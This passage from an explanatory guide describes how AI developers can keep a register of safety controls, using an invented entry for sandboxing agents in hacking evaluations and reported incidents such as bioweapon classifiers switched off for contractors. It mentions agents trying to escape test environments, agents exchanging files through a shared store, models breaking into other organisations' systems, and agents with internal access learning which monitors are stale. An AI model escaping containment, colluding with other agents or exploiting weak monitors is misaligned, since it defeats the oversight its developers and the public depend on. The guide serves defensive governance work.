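| Risk and pathway | A control can be strong against one route to a harm and useless against another |
| Models and settings covered, including internal use | A classifier that screens customers' requests may be off for contractors, staff or test agents |
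| Control objective | A tester needs a statement that could turn out to be false |
| Control and type | An alert is no substitute for a barrier if the harm takes seconds |
| Owner | Someone must have the authority to stop the work when the control fails |
| Dependencies shared with other controls | One broken component can disable controls that look separate |
| Tests of design and operation: method, frequency and tester | A control can pass one and fail the other, and its owner should not be the only tester |
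| Last result and evidence | "Passed" means little without a date, a number of trials, a model version and a link to the log |
| Failings, grade and repair date | The grade determines who must hear about a failing, and the date shows whether the repair is late |
| Residual risk and who accepted it | A named person should have to decide that the remaining risk is tolerable |
| Linked safety-case claim | If the control fails, staff can see which part of the argument fails with it |
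| Events that force a retest | A model can change several times between scheduled tests |

An error that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 shows why the settings and the shared dependencies need their own fields. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them did so inadequately. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and staff who read 92 of those it flagged found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

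A row stating that the classifier blocks requests for help with biological weapons could have been accurate for customers throughout those eleven months. A settings field would have prompted someone to ask about contractors only if the company had listed the platforms as a setting. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. The list of settings should therefore come from records that show every place a model runs, such as records of computing use, rather than from the safety team's memory.

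A single flag, meant only for internal use, had switched off both blocking and logging on these platforms. Because blocking is a preventive control and logging is a detective one, they would have looked like two separate layers of protection. If the register entries for both had listed the flag as a dependency, a reader could have seen that one wrong setting would disable both.

Internal use belongs in the same field because a developer's strongest model is often one the public has never seen. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. The guide explains that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code all call for reports on the safeguards and residual risks of internal use. A developer could draw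 all three reports from the same rows of its register.

### A complete entry

Here is an invented entry from Example AI's register for the control that keeps agents inside a test environment, as of March 1, 2027.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk and pathway | An agent in a hacking evaluation reaches the internet and breaks into another organisation's systems |
| Models and settings covered | Model X, in every hacking evaluation with its cyber safeguards off, whether Example AI or its testing partner runs it. Training runs have a separate entry |
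| Control objective | No agent can open a connection, directly or through another service, to any address outside the test network |
| Control and type | Each agent runs in a virtual machine behind a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic. Preventive, automated |
| Owner | Head of evaluation infrastructure, who can stop any run without asking anyone |
| Shared dependencies | The internal software store, which training runs also use; the firewall log, which the escape monitor reads |
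| Tests | Design: every quarter and before each new model, two security engineers from another department and copies of the model try to escape under supervision. Operation: every hour, a program tries to reach an outside address from each of 50 environments, and internal audit reviews the results monthly |
| Last result and evidence | Design, February 8 to 12: no escape in 400 supervised runs of Model X, but agents in two runs exchanged files through the software store. Operation, February: 33,600 checks due, 33,576 made, none got out. Links to both logs |
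| Failings, grade and repair date | Agents can exchange files through the store: significant deficiency, repair due March 12. One partner environment missed a day of checks: deficiency, repaired and retested February 19 |
| Residual risk and acceptance | An unknown flaw in the firewall or the virtual machines. Jane Example, chief safety officer, judged this risk low and accepted it on February 26, for Model X only, with at most 20 agents running at once until the store is repaired |
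| Safety-case claim | Claim 4.2: "Agents in hacking evaluations cannot reach outside systems" |
| Events that force a retest | A new model or tool; a change to the firewall, virtual machines or store; a new testing partner; an escape at any developer |

The number of checks due matters as much as the number made. "No failures in 33,576 checks" would have been true, but it would have hidden the day when nobody checked the partner's environment.

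The entry also exposes a weakness in the safety case. If the supervised runs resemble real ones, 400 runs without an escape imply an escape rate below about 0.75%, which could still mean as many as 75 escapes in an evaluation with 10,000 runs. Claim 4.2, that agents "cannot" get out, therefore has to rest mostly on an argument about how the firewall works, with the 400 runs as a check on that argument.

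### When the model changes

On March 22, Example AI wants to run the same evaluation on Model Y, which is better at hacking. Nobody has touched the firewall, but five of the twelve fields are now stale:

- Models and settings covered: the entry lists only Model X, so nobody has decided that this control is strong enough for Model Y.
- Last result: the 400 runs show what Model X could not do. They are weak evidence about a better hacker, and the two engineers may no longer be as skilled as the model they are standing in for.
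- Failings: the grade assumed that Model X's agents seldom cooperate. If Model Y's agents do, a shared software store could be a material weakness. The repair is also ten days overdue.
- Residual risk: Jane Example accepted it for Model X only.
- Safety-case claim: claim 4.2 has lost part of its evidence until someone repeats the design test.

The hourly checks are still good evidence that the firewall is on, because the firewall treats a connection the same way whichever model opened it. The objective, owner and shared dependencies haven't changed either. If Model Y came with a new tool, such as a search service that fetches web pages, the pathway would also be out of date, because an agent might be able to send requests out through the service.

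A model can also become more capable without getting a new name. METR's example framework therefore has the developer run light evaluations each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before new teams or tools get access to it. METR proposes these evaluations to measure capability, but the same events would work equally well as triggers for retesting controls. Work has to stop until the retest is done, or staff will be tempted to put it off. Anthropic did this in August 2026, when it kept some of its high-risk training environments paused until someone could review them by hand.

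Staff should add the new results below the old ones and never overwrite them. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reports. Readers can learn from that correction because both versions are public. If a company overwrites its register, nobody can later establish what it believed on the day it approved a run.

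### Checks that software can run

Because every entry has the same fields, a program can search the register for gaps each night:

- Risks with no control. The program has to examine each pathway in each setting. Twelve pathways and seven settings make 84 combinations, and at Anthropic the one for biological weapons on the human feedback platforms would have been empty.
- Controls with no test. Gomez and colleagues include an illustrative risk register in their work on internal audit. It has no controls, only five risks with a rating, a trend and the date of the last assessment. Three of the dates are missing, including the one for help with weapons development, which shares the highest rating.
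- Tests older than the last model change. For Model Y, the program would compare February 12 with March 22 and block the evaluation.
- Several controls that rest on one component. Sorting the entries by dependency would show that Example AI's software store affects both its evaluations and its training runs.
- Overdue repairs. The program should also count how often an owner has moved the date, since a repair that she postpones every month will never appear as overdue.

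These checks detect missing and inconsistent entries but not false ones. If someone at Anthropic had written in good faith that the classifier covered the human feedback platforms, every check would have passed. Internal audit therefore has to pick entries at random and repeat the tests behind them, for instance by sending, from a contractor's account, a harmless request that the classifier is set to block.

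A vague register also makes some of the checks easier to pass. An entry that lists "layered safeguards" as the control for "AI misuse" in "all settings" leaves no combination of risk and setting without a control. An auditor can catch this by asking the owner what result would count as a failure.

### Public and confidential versions

The public version of Example AI's entry could be quite short:

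> The control is network isolation for agents in hacking evaluations of Model X, including evaluations run by partners. Staff independent of the control's owner last tested its design on February 12, 2027, and found no escapes in 400 runs. One significant deficiency is open, and its repair is due March 12. The chief safety officer accepted the remaining risk on February 26.

A customer or journalist can see from this that the control exists, who tested it and whether the company missed its repair date, but an attacker doesn't learn that the weak point is the software store. Once the repair has passed a retest, the company can publish what was wrong.

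Readers inside the company and those bound by confidentiality need different parts of the full version. The board's safety committee needs to see the serious failings, the overdue repairs and the names of those who accepted the remaining risks. An engineer about to change the software store needs to know which controls depend on it, but not which failings are open elsewhere. An outside assessor needs to see everything, including the logs and the old entries.

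Legislators and regulators mostly want to know what a company knew on a given date. After Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, U.S. Representative Greg Casar asked the company whether anyone had noticed unexpected outbound traffic before July 23, and what had happened to the network logs. He complained that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed the question. Anthropic could have answered it quickly if it had kept a record of hourly connection tests.

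Someone has to decide what to leave out of the register's public version. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it redacted text that would increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Its technical staff and some outside reviewers could read the full text, and Anthropic asked the reviewers to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. A register could follow the same rule, although the second ground is open to broad interpretation and the company is the first to judge whether it applies.

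Describing a withheld failing in general terms is usually better than removing it. When Anthropic had a Claude model review a draft of its August 2026 Risk Report against internal records, the model objected that the company had redacted an entire incident when it could have published a general description. A model is hardly an independent reviewer of its own developer's report, but the suggestion is sound. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the confidential register with each public version, so that an investigator given the confidential register years later could confirm that it had not been changed.

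### False precision

A table of ratings can make guesses look like measurements. In the illustrative register from Gomez and colleagues, cyberattacks, theft of model weights and help with weapons development all score 15. If the score multiplies likelihood by impact on scales of one to five, as is common, 15 could mean a moderately likely catastrophe or a very likely event of moderate severity, two risks that a board would want to treat differently.

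Verbal judgements can mislead in the same way, because they can leave out the evidence and disagreement behind them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, the company thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low", and senior staff disagreed about the change. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic based a judgement about its models' research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

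This objection is a good reason to leave out scores that nobody can explain and to record the basis for each judgement next to it. "Low, from a survey of 16 staff, two dissenting" is more informative than "low" or "4 out of 25". The objection is much weaker for the rest of the register, because most fields hold facts that can be exact, such as the date of a test, the number of runs and the name of the owner.

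### Paperwork in place of judgement

A register contains only the risks that someone thought of, but staff may come to treat a full one as proof that the system is safe, as the Nimrod's engineers treated their safety case. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the term "risk management" is now so broad that an organisation could claim to practise it by doing almost anything related to risk.

Keeping the register short reduces the danger. Suppose a developer has 80 controls, and 30 of them depend on how capable the model is and take five working days each to retest. Each new model then requires 150 working days of testing. If the developer releases a major model every 110 days, or about 79 working days, this would occupy about two people full time, which a frontier developer can easily afford. If it listed 1,000 controls in the same proportions, it would need about 24 people, and they would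 probably start copying last quarter's results.

A person should write and sign the judgements in each entry, though developers will be tempted to have a model write them. Software can safely copy dates and counts from logs. When the MIT researchers used AI assistants to extract mitigations from documents, the assistants missed some, merged others and occasionally invented new ones, so the researchers had to check the database by hand. Newer models are probably more accurate than the 2025 models they used, but an invented test result would be far more harmful than an invented mitigation in a catalogue.

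A better way to tell whether a register has become paperwork is to check whether the company ever stops work because of what is in it. If Example AI runs Model Y on March 22 despite five stale fields and an overdue repair, its staff are filling in the register only for the auditor.

### A map for attackers

A confidential register would be one of the most useful documents a thief could steal from an AI developer, because it lists the weak points, the components that several controls share, and the date until which each weakness will probably remain unfixed. Ee and colleagues advised in 2023 that anyone compiling a database of attack techniques should strongly consider limiting public access to it, and a list of one company's unrepaired failings is even more sensitive.

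The register would bring together information that already exists in tickets, emails and test reports, which are often less well protected. Keeping it in one place makes a single theft more damaging but makes the information easier to guard. The company can restrict access row by row, log every reader, and store unresolved failings separately. Naming the controls adds little danger, since the 1,000 controls in the cybersecurity catalogue have long been public.

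The developer's own models might also read the register. The Claude model that reviewed the August report had access to Anthropic's internal Slack channels, documents and code. An agent with similar access to a register could learn which monitor was out of date and which environment had missed its checks. The register's text could also end up in a later model's training data. The same review found that a mechanism Anthropic relied on to keep certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. A developer should therefore store the register where its agents cannot read it, and give that restriction its own entry, with an owner and a test.
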